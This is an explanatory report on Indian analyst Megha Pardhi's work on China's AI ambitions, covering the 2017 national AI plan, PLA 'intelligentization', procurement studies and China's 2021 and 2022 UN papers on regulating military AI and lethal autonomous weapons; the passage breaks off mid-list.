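# Megha Pardhi's analysis of China's AI strategy

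## Megha Pardhi's work and China's national AI plans

Megha Pardhi is an Indian analyst of China's armed forces and technology policy. Between 2021 and 2023, she wrote articles, papers and a newsletter examining what the Chinese government wants from artificial intelligence, chiefly for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). She did most of this work as a research analyst at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bangalore. The policies she studied are part of a larger national effort that China's cabinet, the State Council, first set out comprehensively in July 2017 in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aims for world leadership in AI by 2030.

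### Career and writings

The Takshashila Institution's page *Megha Pardhi* lists a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunication from Pune, a master's in politics and international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, and four languages, including Mandarin. Before joining Takshashila, Pardhi was a research intern at the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank. She also interned at India's foreign ministry. She no longer works at Takshashila.

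Her newsletter, *China Tech Dispatch*, follows Chinese debates about technology and war. It ran roughly weekly through the summer of 2022, stopped for more than seven months, and resumed in April 2023 with two issues on ChatGPT and warfare. Judging by the issue titles, she reads both PLA theory ("Sea Control in the Age of Intelligence") and civilian regulation, such as the internet regulator's rules on online comments.

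Most of her argument appears in five published pieces, four of them co-authored. She wrote the earliest, *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, alone for Asia Times in December 2021. In it she compares a paper that China had just submitted to a United Nations arms-control conference with statements by PLA officers. In January 2022 she and Arjun Gargeyas, a Takshashila colleague, published two pieces on China's plans for technical standards, the issue paper *China's Technical Standardisation Framework* and a shorter article in The Diplomat, *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document*. Both analyse a single government document. *How emerging technologies are driving China's readiness for modern warfare*, which they wrote for the South China Morning Post later that year, uses defence budgets and Chinese strategy texts from 2013 and 2015.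 Also in 2022, she and Swayamsiddha Samal wrote an article for Asia Times on China's data-centre programme, using official statistics and the army's newspaper, PLA Daily.

Almost all of this evidence comes from documents, most of which are statements of ambition. They are good evidence of what officials and officers say they want, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA or Chinese companies can do.

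None of Pardhi's known writings is about the 2017 plan itself, Chinese AI companies or the supply of AI talent. Takshashila's October 2018 study of the plan is by another analyst, Manoj Kewalramani.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the plan on 20 July 2017. Its opening pages, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), rank China second in the world for AI papers and patents and describe it as a leader in voice and visual recognition. They also acknowledge that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that top AI talent is "far from meeting demand".

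From there the State Council laid out three steps, each with a size for the industry:

| By | Main aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

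China planned to develop AI rules alongside the industry, with ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the first AI laws and the ability to carry out security assessments by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030.

Kewalramani (2018) explains in *China's Quest for AI Leadership* that "core" means general technologies that any sector can use, and "related" means applications in particular industries. He also collected estimates of the industry's size in 2017, which ranged from about 15 billion to 34 billion yuan, so the target for 2020 implied growth of roughly four to ten times in three years. The wide range is a reason for caution. There was no agreed definition of an AI company (one count found 1,011 in China, another about 4,040), and officials can reach a target set in yuan more easily if they can widen the category.

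Under the plan's "market-dominant" principle, companies choose the technical routes and take the lead on commercial product standards, while the government plans, supports, regulates and writes the ethical rules. Another basic principle cites the socialist system's ability to concentrate its forces on great undertakings. The State Council put basic theory and shared technologies into a national research megaproject, and asked local governments to build industrial parks and innovation clusters around their existing strengths. It wanted companies to become global leaders in drones, speech recognition and pattern recognition, where China was strong, and it wanted new leading firms in robots, smart cars and virtual reality.

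A few months later, in November 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology named four "national champions", according to Kewalramani. They were the search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, the social media and games company Tencent, and the speech recognition company iFlytek. Each got a field to develop and a promise of government support.

The plan combines training AI talent at home with recruiting it abroad. It called for universities to create AI majors and institutes, admit more master's and doctoral students, and teach "AI + X", which combines AI with another subject such as law, biology or economics. The State Council also wanted to attract foreign scientists through special channels, including the existing Thousand Talents scheme, and through looser arrangements that let experts advise on projects without moving to China. In April 2018, the Ministry of Education set targets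 of 50 textbooks, 50 online courses and 50 research centres by 2020, plus training for 5,000 students and 500 teachers within five years.

Those numbers are small beside the shortage of more than 5 million AI professionals that Kewalramani cites from the People's Daily. But he also cites an estimate by Tencent's research institute of only about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide. The newspaper must have been counting a much broader category of worker, so its figure is a poor measure of how many top researchers China lacked.

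The part of the plan closest to Pardhi's own subject is a short section on what the translators call military-civilian integration. The policy is better known in English as military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, people and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Joshi (2022) writes in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy, the US Response, and Implications for India* that it aims to spur innovation in key sectors and turn dual-use technologies to military ends. Dual-use technologies serve both civilian and military purposes; the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or pick out vehicles in drone footage. The plan called for research institutes, universities, companies and military suppliers to set up regular channels of communication, and for AI to support command, decision-making and defence equipment. It also called for defence technology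 to be transferred to civilian use.

Kewalramani notes that China's leaders made civil-military integration a national strategy in 2014 and put a new commission under Xi Jinping in charge of it in January 2017. The military passages of the AI plan are therefore partly a routine application of an existing policy to a new field. Taken alone, they would be weak evidence that China had a special military purpose for AI.

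### Scale at the price of waste

Kewalramani's main judgment on the plan was that China was accepting waste to achieve scale. He expected overinvestment, overcapacity and products that would struggle to compete abroad.

In his account, Beijing announces a priority and a numerical target, and provincial and city leaders who want promotion and a share of central money announce bigger targets. By May 2018, at least 18 provinces, regions and municipalities had their own AI plans. A Chinese research institute added up the 2020 targets in 12 of them and got 429 billion yuan for the core industry, nearly three times the national goal. Private investors follow the same signals, local governments protect their own firms, and naming champions makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

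He used industrial robots as a preview, since the government had promoted them in the same way a few years earlier. China reached its target of 100,000 robots a year by 2017, three years early. But domestic suppliers' share of the home market, which the policy was supposed to raise, fell from 32.7% in 2016 to 26.8% in 2017.

Kewalramani did not think the plan was bound to fail. He called China's huge market, plentiful capital, educated workforce and easy access to data a "potent recipe" for innovation. He weighed these against rising friction with the United States over technology, Xi's turn to self-reliance, and political controls on research and information that would put off foreign talent.

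Eight years later, the part about waste looks right. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's newest five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard for the power grid or actual demand. Beijing is now trying to stop them. This is almost exactly the mechanism he described, except that the local governments were building data centres instead of AI parks.

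Kewalramani's doubts about competitiveness have held up less well. The success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence in the country's abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), even as a weak economy threatened the funding behind those abilities. China produced world-class results despite the waste. It may also matter that DeepSeek was not one of the four champions of 2017, which fits his view that choosing champions was a poor way to find the most successful companies.

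### Pardhi on the computing network

Pardhi came closest to discussing the national plans in her Asia Times article with Samal about a project called East Data West Computing. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approved eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. People, industry and most of the existing computing hubs are in the east, while the west is rich in renewable energy, so new data centres in the west could do computing for the east. Official data put the country's total computing power at 130 exaflops, or 130 billion billion operations a second (the article mistakenly converts this to 1.3 trillion), with demand expected to grow by more than 20% a year.

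Samal and Pardhi find three declared purposes in the project: more computing power that works as one system, progress towards the climate targets, and a digital economy that reaches the poorer western regions. They add a fourth that the government had not stated, infrastructure for the PLA's modernisation. Their evidence is an article in PLA Daily whose author expects "algorithmic warfare" to pass from the human brain to something like a machine brain. The article shows that military writers want computing power, but not that these hubs will supply it, and Samal and Pardhi claim only that the project is "likely" to contribute.

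They also doubted that the project would be delivered, and saw little sign of work on the ground beyond a few announcements. That assessment is now out of date, as by November 2025 ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence research centre, had reported real progress in building data centres, despite logistical problems. Its analysts also listed the development of the PLA's AI among the project's likely effects. The military link that Samal and Pardhi drew in 2022 is therefore no longer an unusual reading, though it is still an inference from what the hubs could do.

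### AI Plus and the 2026 five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued a directive on its "AI Plus" initiative. The headline targets in CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), are rates of use, whereas those of 2017 were sums of money. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

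The new measure is less open to inflated turnover figures, but it has another weakness. The directive's list of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and watches. If these count towards the 70%, ordinary replacement of old handsets could account for much of that figure, which would then be little evidence of whether factories or hospitals had changed how they operate.

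The directive's six fields are science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Defence is not among them, although the directive mentions using AI for national security. The State Council now asks for AI teaching at every level of education and encourages companies to retain skilled staff with shares and stock options. It also wants better risk management for state investments in AI, which seems to be a lesson from the years Kewalramani described.

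China's fifteenth five-year plan, released in March 2026, puts AI Plus near the centre of economic policy. In the same DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". The plan combines AI with national computing clusters, state purchases of computing services, cheaper computing for small firms, and training datasets.

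Companies are also to have a larger role, with leading firms getting more freedom over technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. The State Council had already promised in 2017 to let firms choose their own technical routes. China makes many of its discoveries in state universities and institutes that have weak ties to business. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes the repeated calls for companies to lead as a tacit admission that this problem is getting worse.

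Observers disagree about how far China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organisation, argues that general intelligence went from a long-term research aim in the 2017 plan to an explicit policy goal by 2025. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, thinks the government steers its companies towards today's AI and says conspicuously little about AGI. For 2017 the evidence favours Costigan's emphasis, because AI with "strong generalization capabilities" takes up one line in a long catalogue of basic research. Later evidence gives Jamestown's view more support. Local governments have run AGI pilots since 2020, and the 2026 plan includes a commitment to "explore" AGI's development. However, the numerical targets of AI Plus are all for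 adoption.

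## AI in China's armed forces and the gap with the United States

Pardhi writes mainly about China's armed forces, which Beijing's civilian AI plans barely cover. She explains most clearly why China wants military AI in an article she wrote with Gargeyas for the South China Morning Post in March 2022. China had set aside 1.45 trillion yuan (about US$230 billion) for defence that year, while the United States expected to spend more than US$770 billion, more than three times as much. Pardhi and Gargeyas argue that China has therefore directed its military modernisation, and its use of technology in war, at narrowing the resulting gap in power.

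### The assassin's mace

The Chinese strategic term for this approach is *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", which Pardhi and Gargeyas also translate as "silver bullet". A weaker power using this approach looks for a technology that can disable something a stronger power depends on, rather than trying to match it ship for ship. For example, an aircraft carrier costs billions of dollars, and a country that can reliably find and hit carriers has less need to build its own. Pardhi and Gargeyas see the concept in Chinese policies that promote dual-use technologies such as AI and big data.

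They trace the route to AI through two official texts, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, and a 2015 white paper on military strategy. Both singled out outer space, the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace. They say this led to the Strategic Support Force, a PLA branch for cyber warfare, electronic warfare and other technical work, which China dissolved in April 2024. Bommakanti and Singh (2024), in *China’s Military Modernisation*, count the creation of one of its successors, the Information Support Force, among the recent improvements in the PLA's structure.

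Both texts date from before AI became central to Chinese military thinking. Xi Jinping's statements are stronger evidence of that shift. He called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces in his report to the 2017 party congress and returned to the theme in 2022.

Pardhi and Gargeyas define "intelligentisation" as the step after "informatisation", an older term for the use of new information and communication technologies. Intelligentisation adds AI, quantum technology, edge computing (processing data close to where sensors collect it) and virtual reality. The trade site Inside Quantum Technology summarised this part of their argument in *Dual-use technologies are driving China’s readiness for modern warfare* (2022). Pardhi and Gargeyas's examples mostly involve quantum technology, including reported successes with a quantum radar and a submarine detector, and a communication network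 that a team under the physicist Pan Jianwei demonstrated in 2021. A definition this wide is hard to test, since progress in quantum communication is not evidence of whether the PLA can use AI.

Other analysts define intelligentized warfare more narrowly, as war in which AI is central to weapons, command and decisions. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* identifies three ingredients that Chinese writers stress. They call data the "new oil", some expect war to become a contest between algorithms, and they want enough computing power to process large amounts of data in real time.

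The PLA wants sensors on satellites, ships and drones to feed a shared picture of the battlefield. Software would merge the data, identify objects, find the points the enemy's forces most depend on, such as a communications hub or command post, and propose strikes against them. In its doctrine, the PLA calls this "multi-domain precision warfare". The aim is to paralyse the opposing force without having to destroy all of it.

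The budget argument explains a good deal, but it has two weaknesses. First, it uses China's announced budget at market exchange rates. Soldiers and Chinese-made equipment cost less in China, so the real difference in what the two armed forces can buy is smaller than three to one. Second, and more seriously, the United States is also pursuing military AI with a much larger budget, so a shortage of money cannot be the only reason a country wants it. Supporting Pardhi and Gargeyas's argument would require evidence that the PLA wants AI for particular tasks that offset American strengths.

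### The newsletter

A July 2022 issue of Pardhi's newsletter is titled "Four Ways to Fight Against an Intelligent Combat System", which suggests that Chinese writers were thinking about how to defeat such systems as well as how to build them.

Her two issues of April 2023 followed a debate about ChatGPT in the Chinese military press. PLA Daily had started it with an article that Zhang's *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT* describes as the armed forces' first public discussion of the software. The article's author saw uses in gathering information and in cognitive warfare, which tries to shape what an opponent's public and commanders believe, but thought human innovation could still provide an edge over the machine. On 13 April Mao Weihao, who teaches at the PLA's Army Command College, added that ChatGPT could quickly analyse public sentiment. ChinaTalk's *The PLA on Generative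 AI*, which includes a translation, interprets him as implying that the United States would use its lead in language models to wage cognitive warfare on others. These are the views of PLA writers, not Pardhi's, but they fit her thesis of a military that measures itself against the United States, as the technology was American and Mao treated it partly as a threat.

After a three-year break, the newsletter returned in spring 2026 with two issues on joint operations, in which different services fight as one force. Both examine PLA Daily articles that use ancient tactics to explain modern ones. The first issue, which Pardhi subtitled "From Bamboo Lances to Drone Swarms", covers an article in which Liu Zhengxu and Li Xiaoyang draw on the Mandarin Duck Formation, a Ming dynasty tactical unit.

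The second, Pardhi's *Modern Joint Operations* (2026), is about an article by Jiang Ying on a battle in 707 BCE, in which the Duke of Zheng defeated his nominal superior, the King of Zhou. Armies of the time usually lined up chariots in front with infantry massed behind. The duke instead attached five-man infantry units to his chariots, in what the sources call the fish-scale formation, so that each group could turn and absorb pressure without breaking up. Jiang concludes that a single branch of the armed forces can rarely decide a battle and that the PLA must integrate its services for "informatized and intelligent warfare". Jiang also praises the duke for sending the wounded king gifts after the victory instead of pursuing him.

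Pardhi checks this account against the *Zuo Zhuan*, the classical chronicle that records the battle. In the chronicle, the infantry stand behind the chariots and fill the gaps, while Jiang places them at the left, right and rear. Pardhi finds Jiang's reconstruction reasonable. She also thinks "fish-trap" is a better name, since the formation probably let the enemy's centre push in and then closed around it.

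Pardhi's own conclusions are about how Jiang writes. Jiang uses one of Xi's best-known phrases, "great changes unseen in a century", without naming him. Pardhi takes this as a sign that institutions have absorbed Xi's way of describing the world so fully that writers no longer cite him. Jiang also quotes, without attribution, a line by the Tang dynasty poet Du Fu against needless killing. Pardhi connects it to a long Chinese tradition of treating the limits of violence as a strategic question, and says this is her own inference.

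Pardhi's third conclusion, that PLA doctrine has "completely absorbed" modern foreign military theory, goes too far. Her evidence is that Jiang borrows Clausewitz's dictum that war continues politics, again without naming him. A single unattributed phrase cannot support that conclusion, and she adds that the PLA accepts Clausewitz case by case and sometimes marks such borrowings for debate. Jiang's use of the dictum does support the smaller claim that a PLA author can now present a Prussian general's idea as ordinary military knowledge.

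### From PLA texts to real capability

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* points out that the newspaper mainly aims to indoctrinate the troops rather than inform them, although its Military Forum section carries more scholarly writing. An article in the newspaper is therefore good evidence of which ideas the leadership is willing to promote.

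A 2025 study in Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal from NDU Press, examines about 370 PLA Daily articles for the benefits that Chinese authors expect from AI. They expect it to relieve commanders of data overload, extract useful information from open sources, speed up decisions and direct firepower more accurately. The large sample guards against treating one enthusiast as typical, but it still shows only what Chinese authors expect.

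Chinese admissions of weakness deserve more weight than claims of strength, because writers for official outlets have little reason to invent failures, although researchers who want funding may exaggerate a problem they hope to solve. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese articles on the technical obstacles to intelligentized warfare. He also cautioned that it was hard to tell how far either country's military had got in developing and adopting AI. In *Overtaking on the Curve*, Lee (2023) reported that most Chinese and many foreign analysts thought the PLA was far from revolutionary uses of AI and was still struggling with the institutional reforms that even ordinary uses required.

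Joint operations are one of those reforms, and they matter for AI because software cannot merge data that the services do not share. The PLA began trying out a new outline for joint operations in 2020. On 30 January 2026, its newspaper announced on the front page that joint training across regions and units had become routine in the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. In *The PLA’s Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase*, Tang (2026) concludes from the same article that the command had only recently made such training regular and was using it to discover problems. This makes it easier to understand why Jiang called, less than four months later, for a "profound transformation" of tactical thinking, since such a call suggests that officers were not yet doing this well.

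Reports of exercises need similar care. Eye on China's *Plug and Play À La PLA* describes a drill in which fighter jets located a ground target and sent its position to a command post, which relayed it to the army's missile launchers. Intelligentized warfare requires this chain, but according to the newsletter, such drills are partly rehearsed, and the services might compete for control of targeting in a real conflict.

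Chinese military writers disagree about how much to leave to machines. Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, accepts that cooperation between people and intelligent machines makes fighting more efficient, but argues that winning still takes human initiative and creativity. According to an article in The Diplomat, described in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, researchers linked to the PLA are working on lethal drone swarms for urban warfare that could strike with minimal human oversight.

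### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement documents are better evidence than essays because they come with a budget and a deadline. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations to bid on a project) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set of documents using keyword searches and a language model, and used a model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese, and focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

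The PLA was looking for AI in every domain of war. It requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and software that predicts how certain kinds of events will develop. Other requests covered recognizing people by their gait, recovering deleted data, and creating and detecting deepfakes.

Many requests were for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, or to counteract American space systems. These requests support Pardhi and Gargeyas's argument in a way the budget comparison could not, because they show that the PLA was seeking AI to offset specific American strengths, much as the idea of the assassin's mace would predict.

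Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA especially values software that helps commanders make decisions, because it hopes to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. This complicates the argument, because it means money is only part of what the PLA lacks. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) makes a similar point, that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience (China last fought a major war in 1979) and mature doctrine. The institution's analysts warn that the shortcut may hide deeper problems in training and in planning campaigns, and they see a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects.

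Most of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues read this as experimentation and rapid prototyping. The requests also seem designed to attract commercial companies that had not worked for the armed forces before, which is what military-civil fusion is supposed to achieve.

The study has limits, as its title indicates. The requests show what the PLA wanted, and armies generally ask for things they lack or have too little of. The study does not cover classified projects, so it may miss the most advanced work. The three researchers did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They also left out references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so anyone checking an example has to ask them for the source.

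CSET has also gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. These are somewhat stronger evidence of capability because they show that the PLA found a supplier, but they do not show that the product worked. Equipment can still have problems after delivery. The Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* discusses a PLA Daily report from April 2026 about a deputy brigade commander who stayed late to solve coordination problems between crewed and uncrewed mine-clearing equipment. The institution's analysts treat the story as a sign of wider difficulties in how the PLA tests, buys and deploys new equipment.

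### The gap in 2026

China has narrowed the military technology gap with the United States since Pardhi and Gargeyas wrote. The Star's *Why China’s rapid military build-up is ‘hardly the whole story’* (2025) reports that China has taken the lead in satellite refuelling and hypersonic missiles. Neither is an AI technology, and the United States is still ahead in AI.

The American lead in AI models is fairly small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), gave the top three places to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. That delay may not matter much for many military purposes. The PLA can run an open model on its own closed networks, and university researchers in China have already used DeepSeek's models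 to build intelligence tools that merge intercepted signals, satellite images and human reports into assessments for commanders.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure is not the ratio between the two countries, but the causes Epoch AI identifies affect the whole of China. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Horinger is also one of the data-centre clusters in the East Data West Computing project, which Pardhi and Samal discussed in 2022.

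China's own chips also show signs of progress. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest Ascend chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. But Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was still seeking advanced American-designed chips in 2023 and 2024, and was using Chinese language models that companies had trained on American hardware.

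The United States has better models and far more computing power than China. This is a difficulty for the idea of AI as an assassin's mace, because such a weapon is most useful when the stronger side cannot easily match it. The PLA appears to know about the gap. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase last spring in PLA commentary on how the United States uses AI in war. Pardhi and Gargeyas could best reply that China does not need better AI than the United States in general. Software that finds submarines in the waters around Taiwan would change the balance there even if American models were superior at everything else. The procurement requests suggest that the PLA is working on such software, but there is no public evidence that it has succeeded.

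Pardhi and Gargeyas compared China with the United States, although both worked in Bangalore and India has a disputed border with China. In January 2026, before an international AI summit in India, Takshashila's current analysts called the PLA's adoption of AI central to India's main security challenge. They urged Indian policymakers to learn what the PLA is training with and where it is having trouble, but did not directly compare India's military AI with China's.

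## China's 2021 proposal to regulate military AI

On 13 December 2021, China submitted a position paper on the military use of AI to a United Nations conference in Geneva. The conference was the sixth review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. The CCW is also the main forum where governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

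Pardhi's Asia Times article appeared later that month. PLA officers were promoting intelligentized warfare while China's diplomats were asking all countries for restraint. She advises readers to take any such calls from Beijing "with a grain of salt" and spends much of the article explaining why.

### The text of the proposal

In 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, which contains eight calls to other governments. Under the proposal, major countries should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", and nobody should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. People must keep control of these weapons and remain responsible for what the weapons do, and governments should try to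 ensure that a person can suspend them at any time. China also wanted limits on the military use of AI data, training for operators, "tiered and categorized regulation" and, eventually, a universal international regime.

In the proposal's last request, which concerned trade as much as war, China asked governments not to overstretch "the notion of national security" and to remove barriers in science and technology. This was probably a complaint about American restrictions on technology sales.

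The paper has no definitions, no list of forbidden weapons, no inspections and no deadlines. Even its demand for human control requires only that a person be able to stop a weapon, not that they approve each attack, so a drone could choose and hit its own targets while an operator watched on a screen.

### Why Beijing might have proposed it

Pardhi thinks Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power and to help set the rules. Her evidence is the proposal's vocabulary, such as "ethics", "multilateralism" and "openness and inclusiveness". She also considers what the proposal might imply about the PLA. The PLA may have already reached the level of AI it wanted, which she calls unlikely, or it may have planned to get there before the talks reached a consensus. She expected the talks to take a long time because governments' positions would differ. She thinks China was likely motivated by fear,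 either that it could not catch up with others or that its capabilities were not good enough.

Earlier in the article, however, she mentions reports that China might be ahead of the United States in integrating AI into its armed forces. She does not name the reports or explain how they fit with a fear of falling behind. They could fit, because an army may put ordinary software into many units while depending on a rival for the best chips and models. Leaders may also doubt equipment that their forces have never used in a war. But such doubt supports only half of her explanation, because leaders who knew they were ahead might lack confidence but would not worry about catching up. Other researchers have collected Chinese admissions of weakness, which suggest that the unnamed reports were less reliable than her claim about China's fear.

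The proposal alone does not show which motive China had, because it required almost nothing of China. A government that only wanted good publicity would write a general paper with no binding limits, and so would one trying to gain time. A government already satisfied with its weapons would want to halt the competition. China's call to limit proliferation fits that motive, but its demand that all countries keep access to the technology does not.

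The passage on absolute advantage is the best evidence in the text that China acted out of fear, since the leading country has the best chance of achieving such an advantage. But China asked for nothing that would have slowed the Americans down. It may have avoided hard limits because they would also have slowed its own effort to catch up, in which case fear and wanting to gain time are the same explanation.

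Outsiders do not have records of China's internal discussions, so the best available evidence of its motives is its conduct over time. If fear drove the proposal, Beijing should lose interest in limits as the PLA improves. If Beijing mainly wanted to look responsible while staying free to act as it chose, its position should stay much the same regardless of the PLA's capabilities, and it should avoid binding commitments.

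China had taken positions on regulating lethal autonomous weapons before its 2021 proposal. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on them, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found no such support in China's next paper, from April 2018. A few days after releasing that paper, China's delegation nevertheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it did not support banning their development or production. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

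Kania raises two possibilities that Pardhi does not discuss. China might have hoped to pressure the United States and other democracies, which are more sensitive to public opinion on such weapons. It might also have wanted human control for its own reasons, since the PLA is a party army with highly centralised command and hesitates to give even its own people much autonomy. This second explanation is the most charitable one for the human-control passages, and it is plausible because a government can believe in a principle that it also uses for publicity.

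### The checkpoint camera

Pardhi also doubts that general rules on military AI can work. The term AI covers many applications, including customer-service chatbots and film recommendations, and civilian data can train a model that soldiers later use. Her best example is the face-detection technology at security checkpoints, which could also help an army find and kill an enemy's leaders in wartime. (Identifying the leaders would strictly require face recognition, since detection only finds that a face is present.) She concludes that "blanket regulation on AI is not possible".

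This is a strong argument against regulating the technology itself. An inspector might find the same code in both places, and a ban on developing it would shut down the checkpoint as well as the assassination programme.

This objection is much weaker against rules on how a technology is used. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers for surgery, surveying and military range-finding. Governments could likewise ban weapons from firing on a person because of a facial-recognition match, unless a human has decided on that attack, and still let airports use facial-recognition cameras.

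Pardhi's objection still applies to checking compliance. A rule could be written, but it would be hard to enforce because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

China's 2021 paper proposed "tiered and categorized" rules, which would treat different systems differently, rather than blanket regulation. Pardhi's argument works best against the paper's restriction on the military use of AI data, because the photographs that train a checkpoint's software could also train a weapon's.

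### Two comparisons with nuclear weapons

Pardhi sees two parallels with nuclear policy in the proposal. One is the word "proliferation", which she says people mostly use about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. She relies on remarks by Li Song, which the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* paraphrased as a call for greater oversight to reduce the risk of military AI proliferation. She infers that China views AI as a weapon of mass destruction, and that a few countries would therefore dictate the rules, as happened with nuclear arms.

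Her case has more support than one paraphrased remark. The position paper also uses the phrase "proliferation risks", and diplomats tend to choose such terms carefully. It also refers to "global strategic balance and stability", and its insistence on every country's right to peaceful uses resembles the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese officials may well have been drawing on nuclear vocabulary they knew.

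But Chinese officials could use the word "proliferation" without putting AI in the same class as nuclear bombs, since diplomats also use it for missiles and small arms. China took its proposal to a convention on conventional weapons, and in a later working paper for the same convention, China (2025) still discussed military AI alongside landmines as a matter of conventional arms control. China also wanted armies to be able to keep using AI, provided people stayed in control. The word is good evidence only that Chinese officials worried about military AI spreading.

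The proposal also includes the line that military AI should never be "a tool to start a war". Pardhi compares this to no first use, a pledge not to be the first to use a weapon, which China has made about its nuclear weapons since 1964. Both let a country own the weapon and restrict only when it may use it.

The two restrictions differ, though, if another country attacks China with conventional forces. No first use forbids China to respond with nuclear weapons, but the line about AI lets it use every AI system it has, because it did not start the war. The line adds little to the United Nations Charter, which already prohibits aggression with any weapon, and governments almost always describe their own wars as defensive.

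No first use also depends on everyone being able to recognise the first use. Unlike a nuclear explosion, the first use of software that sorts satellite photographs before the fighting begins is nearly impossible to recognise.

Pardhi doubts that such a promise would be credible. She points out that most military AI at the time helped with decisions, simulations and precision, and could not typically start a war, but that a fully autonomous system might misfire or miscalculate. A promise about intentions would not prevent such an accident, but the paper also requests a way to suspend weapons at any time, which would do more to prevent one.

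### From the 2022 working paper to the Shenzhen meeting

On 28 December 2021, the technology site The Next Web dismissed the position paper as "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*. The article quoted Pardhi's sentence about fear and mentioned her view that China probably wanted to look responsible. It left out the possibilities that the PLA had reached its goal or soon would, and the reports that China might be ahead.

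The Next Web mainly criticized China for not mentioning restrictions on weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves. This was a little unfair, since the proposal included a passage on human control, but China had avoided naming such weapons.

It named them in August 2022, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

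- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes in its task or controls it at any point.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

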